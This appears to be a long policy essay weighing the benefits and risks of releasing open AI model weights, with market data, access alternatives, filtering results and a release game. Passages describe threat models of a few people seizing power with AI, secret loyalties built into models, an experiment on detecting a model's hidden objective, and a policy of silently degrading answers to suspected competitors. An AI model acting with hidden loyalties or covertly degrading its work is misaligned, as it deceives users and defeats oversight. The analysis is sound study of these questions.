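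Closed developers also compete with one another. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's share of the enterprise market fell from 50% to 27%, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and a third company's rose from 7% to 21%. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares, and American competition authorities regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. These three companies alone contributed 50² + 12² + 7² = 2,693 in 2023 and 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770 in 2025. The market was therefore highly concentrated in both years, even though OpenAI lost nearly half its share.

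Few of those gains can have come from customers switching providers. The National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* summarises an earlier Menlo survey in which only 11% of teams had recently switched. Open weights may therefore increase competition most for new projects, whose owners haven't yet committed to a provider.

Prices are better evidence for the claim than market shares. Competition among hosts keeps the price of an open model close to the cost of running it, so closed developers have to persuade customers that a better model is worth the higher price. Closed developers face this pressure even if most of their customers never switch to an open one.

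### Refusal, surveillance and disconnection

The provider of a closed model can refuse a customer, read what the customer sends, or end the service. No provider can do this to someone who runs a downloaded model on a private machine. Amodei considers the developer's loss of control a danger of open weights. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), supporters see it as the strength of open models, because no single company can decide who uses them or how.

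Providers do use these powers. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski thinks the deeper fault was that the company assumed the decision was its to make. A researcher with a copy of the weights would at least have known that the model had not changed.

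Governments can also cut off customers' access to a provider's models, as the US government did when its export controls took Fable and Mythos offline. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), investors and executives objected to case-by-case decisions about who gets access and said they wanted clear rules. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* describes such decisions as "a new form of power" and leaves open whether companies or governments should hold it.

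States are also customers of AI companies, and some can replace a provider more easily than others. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude in a dispute with Anthropic and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). The US could replace a provider that quickly because it has several AI companies on its territory. For a small country with no AI industry, a downloaded model may be the only protection against losing access.

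### Chinese weights in American companies

Users who escape one kind of dependence may acquire another. In 2026 two US House committees spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese open models. The Republican chairs, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, announced the results on 20 November in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The investigation found that both start-ups and large companies were adopting the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise, as Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

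IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from Moonshot, and the public learned of this only when an independent developer recognised it. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so a survey of spending can miss much of the use of these models.

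In the joint report for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen compare these models to Huawei's network equipment. American carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen also suspect a plan, citing researchers at a Chinese state academy who had written of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

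The comparison with Huawei is only partly right, because what the supplier can still do depends on how the customer uses the model.

| Can the supplier... | Closed service | Model run on the customer's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the current model? | Yes | No |
| Change it without notice? | Yes | No |
| See the customer's data? | Usually | No |
| Shape its behaviour during training? | Yes | Yes |
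| Withhold the next version? | Yes | Yes |

Replacing a model can also be quicker than replacing equipment on thousands of towers. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but it could stop using Chinese models for most other purposes almost immediately. Replacement will be harder for companies that, like many of Cursor's customers, don't know a Chinese model is inside a product they bought.

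The last row of the table shows the more serious problem. The chairmen warn in the House Homeland Security Committee report that licences are becoming stricter for big business users, as Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 already is. They also mention reports that Beijing has considered withholding China's best models from foreign users. If it did, Airbnb could keep its current Qwen models, but they would gradually become outdated. Many others would be in the same position. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) found more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face in March 2026.

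A single order from Beijing could stop Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu from publishing weights, so a user who fears such an order should count the four as one source. Open weights therefore make a company less dependent on others for the model it already has, but it relies on a few publishers for the next one. A strong open model from another country would reduce that dependence more than one from a fifth Chinese laboratory would. The chairmen want the United States to build one, and they also propose limiting Chinese models in federal work and critical infrastructure. Amazon's Ergo is a start, though it was about six months behind the best closed models.

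### Who owns the chips

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made a more fundamental criticism in *Nature* in 2024, arguing that openness alone leaves power in AI as concentrated as before. They granted that it lets outsiders inspect, reuse and extend a model. But the largest technology companies still control most of the computing power and much of the data, and they can profit from what outsiders build. An essay for the AI Now Institute, which draws on an earlier version of their paper, treats openness as one tool among several and also recommends public computing facilities and tougher antitrust enforcement.

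A calculation in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) helps show why chips matter so much. Davidson and colleagues expect the largest AI company to have about 10²³ operations per second available by 2030. Estimates of the human brain's computation range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI systems were as efficient as brains, the company could run between 1 million (10²³ / 10¹⁷) and 10 billion (10²³ / 10¹³) of them at once. A university with a ten-thousandth of the chips could run the same weights, but its workforce would be only 100 to 1 million copies.

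How much this objection matters depends on what people want open weights for. A newspaper that wants to search leaked documents in private doesn't need a million copies, or even the best model, so the objection barely weakens the argument about refusal and surveillance. It is stronger against the hope that open weights will increase competition, because cloud companies can collect rent whichever model customers choose. It is strongest against the hope that open weights will protect people from someone seizing power, because those people would have to be strong enough to resist an opponent who may own most of the chips.

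### How a few people could seize power with AI

Davidson and colleagues are concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They point out that even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse orders. Sufficiently advanced AI could weaken that check in several ways. Machines that replace soldiers and officials could obey one leader alone. An executive could secretly build a loyalty into an AI system, which could pass it on to the successors it helps design. A few people could also have exclusive access to capabilities that nobody else can match.

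Open weights help most against exclusive access to AI capabilities. Davidson and colleagues argue that if everyone had the same capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could hold it in check. Publication may also help people detect secret loyalties, though weights alone might not be enough. In one experiment, a team that could only query a model failed to find its deliberately hidden objective, while teams that also had the training data found it. Inspecting a published model also would not protect people from secret loyalties in a different model used by the army.

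Open weights may worsen the problem of obedient machines. A closed provider can refuse to help a government spy on its opponents, although the Pentagon's quick change of supplier suggests that such refusals are a weak defence. When a government runs its own copy of a model, no provider can refuse. The House committees found a Chinese military project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network with no internet connection. Open weights give an independent newspaper and a repressive ministry the same freedom from their suppliers, so the second claim about decentralisation can work against the third.

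Davidson and colleagues recommend wide access to some capabilities and restricted access to others. They would usually share strategic capabilities widely, but would give hacking capabilities first to people who secure critical systems. They want employees and auditors to have the capabilities needed for AI research, so that nobody can build a secret loyalty that others can't detect. Military capabilities should not spread widely, but several government bodies should oversee them.

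Rulers have long divided coercive power among rival forces to make coups harder. According to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), the equivalent for AI works only if no single coalition can block every route by which a government could recover control of its systems. Suppose a government can run its emergency services on either a closed model or an open one, but the same cloud company hosts both. That company can block both routes. If the government moves the open model to its own machines, the company can no longer block both. Open weights make this move possible, but the government also has to buy the machines.

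### Models that only their makers can use

An open model is a weaker counterweight to the leading companies if they secretly have much better models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (November 2026), Mills reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

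The sources did not measure the gap, but there was public evidence that it existed. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In August, Anthropic had disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the model was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic described such exploratory models as a normal part of research and had no plans to release this one.

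A company that withholds a model's weights from the public for safety may still use the model itself to do research and build the next one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company develops intelligence and cyber capabilities of a kind that used to belong to states, but without democratic checks. Even without anyone planning a coup, a government could come to depend on the company for its most important operations. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility extends to how it uses its own models.

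Internal models also make the usual measurements of the gap between open and closed models less informative. Davidson and colleagues cite Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic developed between January and March 2024 and released in June, so insiders had it roughly three months before customers did. If that delay is still typical, an open model that trails the best product by four to seven months on cyber tasks trails the best internal model by seven to ten months. If the leading companies stopped selling their best models, open models could catch up with everything on the market while falling further behind the companies' internal models.

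### A leader with a six-month lead

Suppose the head of an AI company, or a president who controls one, has 70% of the world's AI chips and an unreleased model six months ahead of the best open one. Everyone else has the open model and the other 30% of the chips.

With the public model, courts, newspapers and opposition parties could keep using AI after the leader had closed their accounts. Programmers could find and repair some of the flaws that the leader might exploit, lawyers could work through large numbers of emergency decrees, and rival laboratories could build on the weights to make a better model. But a model as large as Kimi K3 needs specialised machines, and people who rent theirs from the leader would lose them. Having the public model also would not help anyone discover that the secret one existed.

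A rough calculation shows how the answer changes with the length of the lead. Davidson and colleagues put the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance at a third of what it was a year earlier. Suppose, as a simplification, that the computing needed to do a given piece of work falls equally fast. With a lead of *t* years, the leader can then do

(70 / 30) × 3^*t*

times as much work as everyone else combined.

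Progress could also speed up once AI systems do all of the AI research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would then bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months, which is nine times the normal pace. A six-month lead at that pace would equal four and a half years of normal progress.

| Leader's head start | Advantage at the normal pace | Advantage at nine times that pace |
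|---|---|---|
| One month | 2.6 to 1 | 5.3 to 1 |
| Six months | 4 to 1 | about 330 to 1 |
| Two years | 21 to 1 | Too large to be meaningful |

If the leader is one month ahead of the public model at the normal pace, nearly all of its advantage comes from chips. The public model has done about as much as a model can to reduce that advantage, and dividing up the chips would help more than another release. With a six-month lead, a coalition of everyone else has a quarter of the leader's capacity, which might be enough if the courts, most of the army and the tax office are also on its side. With a two-year lead, the public model can keep ordinary institutions running, but it is no longer a serious counterweight. At the faster pace, even a six-month lead is probably too long.

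The table leaves out any task that a weaker model can't do at all. In the government tests on Chrome flaws, for example, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which the strongest closed models achieved about half the time. More copies of K3 might not have changed that. So a few months' lead could be decisive if the leader's plan depends on breaking into military systems, but could matter much less if it depends on outarguing the opposition. The assumption that everyone else works together also overstates their strength, since a leader planning a coup would try to keep them divided.

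Without any open model, the outsiders would have to rely on rival AI companies. Davidson and colleagues warn that a leading company could lobby for restrictions on its rivals or even sabotage their training. Rivals with good closed models might well help the outsiders more than a six-month-old public model would, but the leader would know which companies to target, whereas nobody could restrict or sabotage every copy of a published model.

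### The power to destroy

Spreading capability in this way also gives it to people who want to cause harm. The forum post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI* asks what North Korea, Iran or Russia could do with open models just one year behind the frontier, given the armies and hackers they already have. The House chairmen describe a smaller but real case, in which someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

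Supporters of decentralisation can reply that a few holders of advanced AI could do greater harm, with less to stop them. An attacker with a downloaded model still faces banks, police forces and armies that have AI too, while a successful coup leader might have no one left to oppose them. Davidson and colleagues think such a leader could replace even loyal supporters with AI systems and perhaps stay in power indefinitely. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to prevent this outcome as well as a reason not to publish dangerous weights.

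An example with invented numbers helps to compare the two dangers. Suppose that publishing a model would give a million people a new means of mass harm, and that each has a one in ten million chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%.

Suppose also that three leaders have exclusive access to advanced AI, and each has a 1% chance per year of seizing power with it. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is about 3%. Publication may seem the lesser danger if a seizure of power would be more than 3.2 times as bad as an attack.

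That would be right only if publication removed the danger from the leaders entirely. If publication halves each leader's chance of success, a seizure of power has to be about 6.4 times as bad to justify publication. If the public model is so far behind that it lowers each leader's chance by only a tenth, the figure rises to about 32. The argument that openness protects against tyranny therefore depends heavily on how much a public model would hinder a leader with a better model and more chips. The argument is much easier to make for a model that gives nobody a new means of mass harm, because even slight protection is then worth having.

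The Chatham House essay cites Nick Bostrom's favourable view of openness in the short and medium term, and his concern about centralised control. But Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, also warned in a 2017 paper on openness in AI that sharing code and scientific results could tighten the race to advanced AI until no developer could win while using a safety method that caused a delay. A smaller lead makes the leader less able to dominate others, but also less able to slow down. Which effect matters more depends partly on whether one expects the leader to use a long lead to improve safety or to gain power.

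Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, fears concentrated power but doesn't want every technology to spread. In a 2023 essay he proposed "defensive accelerationism", or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people without putting a central authority in charge, such as cleaner indoor air and more secure software. In a January 2025 follow-up he said he would consider a temporary worldwide cut in large-scale computing power if the danger from AI became urgent. Applied to open weights, his approach favours publishing models that help mostly with defence, but it gives less guidance on general-purpose models that are equally good at attack.

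For dangerous capabilities, Davidson and colleagues propose giving access to several trusted parties, such as auditors, AI safety institutes and representatives of different branches of government. This would prevent a monopoly without giving the capabilities to the general public. But somebody has to choose those parties and maintain their access, and a leader preparing to seize power would have a strong reason to replace them with allies. Such a leader could not withdraw an older model whose weights were already public in the same way, so other people might still have it after losing access to the better one.

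## Whether the benefits require releasing the most capable weights

Giving several trusted parties access to a dangerous model is one of many ways to get some of the benefits of open weights without publishing them. A benefit counts in favour of releasing the weights only to the extent that these alternatives can't provide it. If scientists could run the same experiments through a secure service, the experiments are a reason to set up that service rather than publish the weights.

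Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) gave this least-release test its first full treatment in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They took three benefits of openness (outside evaluation, faster progress and wider control over AI) and asked how much publishing a model would add to each, and what else could achieve the same benefit. One of their examples is a drug-discovery system that could also design poisons. A designated laboratory could run it in a controlled setting and share the medicines, so patients would benefit even if few people used the model. They concluded that some future models would be too risky to publish, "at least initially".

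Let *B* and *H* again be the good and the harm that publication does to everyone except the developer, and let *B*′ and *H*′ be the good and the harm of the best alternative. Publication is better only if

*B* − *B*′ > *H* − *H*′.

Suppose publishing the weights brings 100 units of benefit and 60 of harm, while a secure service for vetted users brings 80 units of benefit and 10 of harm. Publishing would leave people 40 units better off than secrecy, but the service would leave them 70 units better off. Choosing publication over the service would add 20 units of benefit and 50 of harm.

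That result assumes that somebody provides the service. If the developer provides it with probability *p* and otherwise keeps the model to itself, the alternative is worth 70*p* on average. Publication is then better whenever *p* is below 40/70, or about 57%. So a service that has only been proposed in policy papers is a weak argument against a release.

### What has changed since 2023

Seger and colleagues hoped that developers would build research interfaces with generous fine-tuning access. Closed developers have since offered the public much less than that, and OpenAI is shutting down its self-service fine-tuning, which strengthens this part of the case for open weights.

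The research benefit has also grown. In 2023, interpretability methods could not yet handle the largest models, so Seger and colleagues thought that releasing such models would do little for that field. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites independent safety research made possible by the release of DeepSeek R1, a near-frontier model.

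The possible harm has also grown. The models of 2023 were arguably not capable enough for the most extreme misuse, but open models now write working exploits.

Finally, open models have moved closer to closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Epoch AI put the lag at 5 to 22 months in 2024, depending on the task. In July 2026, AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months for cyber tasks. Publishing a model usually adds less benefit and less harm when a comparable open model already exists, so the test matters most for a model that would be more capable than any existing open one.

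### Structured access

A developer can give chosen outsiders deep access to a model without publishing its weights. It can offer a research interface that exposes more of the model than customers see, let approved groups download the weights, or run a sandbox in which researchers work with the model but can't copy it. Özcan and colleagues compare approved downloads to the UK Biobank, which shares health data only with researchers it trusts to protect it. If the access covers activations and training as well as answers, most safety research could go ahead without the weights being published.

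Researchers would lose some independence, however. Seger and colleagues describe "independence by permissions", in which academics do sound work but can study only the questions that the developer's permissions allow. Researchers may not know what to ask for, because the developer has little reason to reveal everything it knows about its model. A company with too many applicants may also favour those who suit its interests. Seger and colleagues suggest that a body representing several interests should decide who gets access, and name the British taskforce that later became AISI as a candidate.

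Approved downloads give researchers more freedom, since they run the model on their own machines, but any copy can leak. If each recipient had a 1% chance of losing the files, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten recipients and 63% with a hundred. The developer can put a hidden fingerprint in each copy to find out who lost it, but can't undo the leak. Approved downloads therefore work much better for a handful of laboratories than for all the world's universities.

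Restricted access preserves other benefits less well. Defenders can use the model only if someone thought to select them. The developer remains the only seller, so hosts can't compete to offer the model cheaply, though a publicly funded host could keep the price down. Outsiders can adapt the model to a local use or a language with few speakers only as far as the developer allows. Seger and colleagues suggest letting outsiders write plug-ins that the developer or an auditor would review first, which would preserve some of the variety of adaptations.

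Structured access does least to protect against concentrated power, because the developer still decides who gets access. Fortune (2026) reported in July that only a small number of companies in Anthropic's Glasswing programme could use Mythos 5, reportedly the most capable model for cyber tasks at the time. Anthropic had good reasons for the limit, but it left everyone else dependent on Anthropic's judgment.

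The developer's ability to withdraw access matters less to a scientist than to an opponent of the developer. A developer usually has little to gain by turning a scientist away, and a scientist who is turned away loses a project. A newspaper or rival company that wants protection from the developer needs access most when the developer has the strongest reason to withdraw it, so access that is reliable nearly all the time can still be useless as protection.

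Seger and colleagues reply, in effect, that open weights were never a good way to control AI companies. Someone who downloads a model gets no say in what the company builds next. They suggest more direct methods, such as citizens' assemblies, or a "golden share" that can outvote all others, held by a trust run by a representative sample of the public. These would probably give the public more influence over a company's decisions than publishing weights would. But they work only while the company and the courts respect them, whereas a downloaded model keeps working regardless.

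### Publishing after a delay

A developer can also wait to publish a model's weights until more capable models exist. Casper and colleagues recommend research on staged deployment, in which the developer limits access at first and can still change its plans if people use the model in unexpected ways. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn its open model gpt-oss-120b in the same way.

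Some open-weight developers already delay releasing their models' weights. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered it more widely through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This example comes from the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

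Most safety research can wait several months, and so can most people who want a model in their own language. Users still gain independence from the provider, though with an older model. Hosts can compete to offer that older model, which puts only indirect pressure on the price of the newest one. Defenders lose more from a delay because attackers may find a substitute in the meantime, though a defender-first window would protect those who get early access. Each month of delay also adds to a powerful leader's advantage over the people trying to resist them.

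Releasing a model's weights later does less harm if people use the delay to repair software, prepare vaccines or test the model, or if attackers have by then obtained something equally good elsewhere. The delay alone does not make the model safer. A model that can help someone make a pandemic virus can still do so when the best closed model is two generations ahead.

In their framework, Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend only light precautions for releasing open-weight models that are much less capable than the best closed models. But providers of closed models can monitor and ban users, so an attacker may be unable to use a closed model for the same purpose as an open one. It would be better to compare a new release with what attackers can already use.

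### Tiers by capability

Under a tiered system, weaker models are open to everyone, and access becomes stricter as models become more capable. Toh and Jain (2026) propose three tiers in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. The lowest tier is for learning and includes open models with deliberately limited abilities. The middle tier is for research and development and has more capable models, which may require users to register and prove their identity. The highest tier is for frontier models, which only vetted organisations could use and nobody could download freely. Independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes would assign the tiers, so that developers would not decide alone who gets access.

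Schools, speakers of small languages, firms with modest needs and the many safety researchers who work on small models would keep most of what they have now. Hosts could still compete, and users could still run models privately, but only with models below the line. Defenders without access to the most capable models would have to rely on weaker ones, which is a serious loss if attackers have obtained stronger ones.

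Toh and Jain place a model in the highest tier that any of their criteria indicates, and one criterion is the model's declared purpose. A model offered for running critical infrastructure would therefore go into the top tier even if its abilities were modest, and its weights could not be public. Yet a power company has an unusually good reason to want a model that no supplier can switch off.

Much also depends on whether the top tier's lower boundary moves. Toh and Jain describe the tier as "at or near the frontier", but they also want tests for dangerous capabilities to count most in setting the boundary. If the boundary follows the frontier, every model eventually becomes eligible for release, including dangerous ones. If it stays at a fixed level of danger, dangerous models remain closed, but the gap between public models and the best ones keeps growing.

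In the earlier calculation, a leader with 70% of the world's AI chips but no better models than anyone else can do 2.3 times as much work as everyone else combined. If public models then stopped improving, the ratio would rise to 7 to 1 after one year and 63 to 1 after three.

Özcan and colleagues propose making openness proportional to demonstrated safety. They ask whether some models will eventually be too capable for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them, and accept that this may be the safest course. Only the few organisations that built those models or had permission to use them would then have access.

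### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

A developer can try to keep a dangerous ability from forming by removing the relevant material from the training data. If this works, it preserves more of the benefits than the other alternatives. Anyone can immediately download the model, adapt it to a language with few speakers, host it in competition with the developer, or run it where no provider can interfere. Researchers can study everything about the model except the missing ability.

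In October 2026, Moonshot provided a rare comparison through Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. The company traced the improvement to security material in two later stages of training, one using a broad collection of data and the other using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed the security material from both stages but kept the general programming tasks.

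Moonshot then tested versions trained with and without the material on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each version received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of an attacker's choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's results for two other open models.

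| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Without the filter, the new model would have scored 57.2 points higher than its predecessor. Filtering removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. An attacker with the released version would fail twice as often as one with the unfiltered version, but would still succeed on four tasks out of five.

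Filtering looks more successful when judged by Moonshot's own goal of not extending what freely available models can do. The unfiltered version would have raised the best open score in the table from 85.7% to 90.5%. The released version scored below DeepSeek's model, so it added no marginal risk on this test. But AISI found that K3.1 Pro was the first open model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, so even the filtered version extended what open models can do in long attacks.

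The comparison tested only filtering late in training. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains, so it could have kept any hacking knowledge K3 already had. Filtering from the beginning might have removed more of that knowledge, but it would have cost more because Moonshot would have had to train a new model from scratch.

The filter seems to have done little damage to the model's ordinary programming ability. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The unfiltered version's score on the same test would measure the filter's effect more directly. Defenders did lose some help from the model, because they need many of the same skills as attackers. According to Maier, Moonshot argues that open access helps people check old code that rarely gets a security review. A filter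 that stopped more attackers would probably also make the model less useful for this work. Similarly, the model would help people resisting a powerful leader with most of their work, but it would be worse at securing their systems.

K3.1 Pro therefore offers limited support for filtering as a compromise in cybersecurity. It shows that a developer can avoid some of the increase in danger, apparently without giving up much, but the model was still very good at hacking. Moonshot also relied on delay, noting that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

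### How well safeguards for open weights work

Filtering works better when the dangerous knowledge belongs to a distinct field. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology. One method used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it discarded many harmless documents. Filtering has been less durable against simple tendencies, such as toxic language, and against narrow scientific topics. An attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective, which suggests that results depend heavily on the details of the method. Whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security is still unknown.

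Concordia AI and Z.AI point out that a user can give even a well-filtered model the dangerous knowledge it lacks, through documents or search tools. Filtering should therefore hinder a novice who doesn't know what to look for more than an expert who already has the papers. Researchers are also trying to confine selected abilities to separate modules, which a developer could leave out of the public version, but so far they have demonstrated this only on a small scale.

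Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems in five areas of research: choosing the training data, making safeguards harder to remove, testing what a model could do after someone tampers with it, releasing models in stages, and tracing modified copies. They consider research on open-weight safeguards limited so far, and no existing method gives reliable protection. Developers can realistically hope only to make safeguards difficult and expensive to remove. That may be enough to stop a casual offender, but a developer applying the least-release test should assume that a well-funded attacker will have the model without its safeguards.

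### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework, published in November 2026, covers open models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the frontier. It groups the benefits of openness under oversight, research, adoption and the diffusion of power. Adoption includes cyber defence, offline use, privacy and adaptation to neglected languages.

This list is fuller than Seger and colleagues', particularly on defence and private use. But Concordia AI and Z.AI say the benefits alone can't determine whether to publish a particular frontier model. In their view, a developer is often choosing between different ways of giving access, not between publishing a model and withholding it. This is close to the least-release test, even though Z.AI's own business includes publishing weights.

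They recommend that developers take precautions at a lower level of capability for an open release than for a closed one, because an open release has no monitoring or access controls to limit the harm. It reaches ordinary users, skilled programmers, professional teams and well-funded groups at the same time, and the more skilled can pass a dangerous version to the rest. So the developer should judge the model by the most that a well-resourced group could get it to do, even if the original version behaves well.

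The developer then weighs that danger against society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm. Better cybersecurity, checks on orders for synthetic DNA and public education about misinformation could all make a release safer, so a model that is too dangerous to release today might be acceptable in two years. Releasing the model could also increase resilience by helping defenders, provided they adapt faster than attackers benefit from it.

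The framework leads to one of three decisions. If the model's remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even after modification, the developer publishes the model. If the risk is tolerable only with precautions, the developer stages or restricts access. If the model crosses a red line, such as by posing a serious biological threat, the developer suspends the release. The framework relies on overall judgment rather than a formula, so a developer eager to publish could easily reach the answer it wanted.

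It is harder to decide whose resilience should count. Concordia AI and Z.AI refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but published weights reach every society. Z.AI can't publish a model only for countries with well-protected hospitals. The least protected countries may matter most for cyberattacks, and the whole world's defences matter for an epidemic. A developer that considers only its own country's resilience could publish years too early.

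### What each alternative preserves

The table compares each alternative with publishing the full model immediately. The entries are judgments based on the reasons above, and better safeguards or more generous access could change them.

| Benefit | Structured access | Delayed release | Tiers by capability | Filtered weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Mostly, on the developer's terms | Mostly, some months late | Mostly, on weaker models | Mostly, except on the missing ability |
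| Defence | Only for those admitted | Late, except for those with early access | With weaker models, unless admitted to the top tier | Yes, except for skills lost in filtering |
| Competition | Very little | Mostly for older models | Below the top tier | Yes |
| Small languages and local uses | As far as the developer allows | Yes, later | Mostly | Yes |
| Independence from the provider | Little or none | Yes, with an older model | Yes, with a weaker model | Yes |
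| Protection against concentrated power | Very little | Less with each month of delay | Less each year if the line stays fixed | Mostly, but weaker for securing systems |

A developer can also combine these alternatives. Suppose it gives researchers and selected defenders immediate access, filters out hazardous biology, and publishes the weights after six months. Publishing the full model immediately would then mainly add the hazardous biology and six months of use for everyone who wasn't admitted. The biology would mostly benefit a fairly small number of specialists, whom the developer could admit individually. The six months would matter most to people who fear what a company or government might do with exclusive access, and they are the people least able to rely on that company or government to grant them access.

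## How the benefits change the case for restraint

Several developers can now train models of similar ability, so what one achieves by publishing or holding back depends on what the others do. According to the shared-risk argument, they should all hold back together. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, helps to work out whether that conclusion still holds when releases bring benefits as well as harm. The payoffs below are invented, but the reasoning holds for many other values.

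### A release game for two developers

Suppose two developers have each trained a dangerous model, and each must decide whether to publish the weights without knowing what the other will do. If either publishes, both suffer 3 units of harm, for example from attacks on their own systems. The harm is the same if both publish, because an attacker needs only one model. A developer that publishes alone gains 2 units in users and influence, and the other loses 2. If both publish, each gains 1.

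| One developer's payoff | The other holds back | The other publishes |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 0 | −3 − 2 = −5 |
| It publishes | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 + 1 = −2 |

A developer that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, since 0 is more than −1. If it expects its rival to publish, it does better by publishing, since −2 is more than −5. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one in which both publish and one in which neither does, and both developers prefer the second. To reach it, they need to trust each other but don't need to be generous. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but who can each leave to catch a hare alone.

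*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives a formula for games of this type that shows how much the developers need to trust each other. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth −5(1 − *p*) on average and publishing is worth −*p* − 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better only if *p* is above 75%. Two developers that are each 70% sure the other will hold back will both publish, even though both would prefer that neither did.

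### Adding the benefits

Now suppose a release by either developer also gives each of them a benefit *b*. Outsiders who study the weights might discover a better training method or repair software that both companies use, and a developer that held back can profit from this as much as one that published. Each developer's payoff is still 0 if both hold back, but it becomes *b* − 1 for publishing alone, *b* − 2 if both publish, and *b* − 5 for holding back alone.

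| Benefit to each developer | Type of game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Stag hunt | Both hold back if they trust each other enough |
| Between 1 and 2 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both publish, though both would prefer joint restraint |
| Above 2 | No conflict | Both publish, and both prefer this to joint restraint |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. With *b* = 1.5, a developer whose rival holds back gets 0.5 by publishing and 0 by holding back. If the rival publishes, the developer gets −0.5 by publishing and −3.5 by holding back. So both publish and get −0.5 each, although both would get 0 if they both held back.

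Restraint becomes fragile even before *b* reaches 1. The trust each developer needs is now 3 / (4 − *b*), which rises from 75% with no benefit to 86% at *b* = 0.5 and 97% at *b* = 0.9, a level of confidence few companies have in what a competitor will do.

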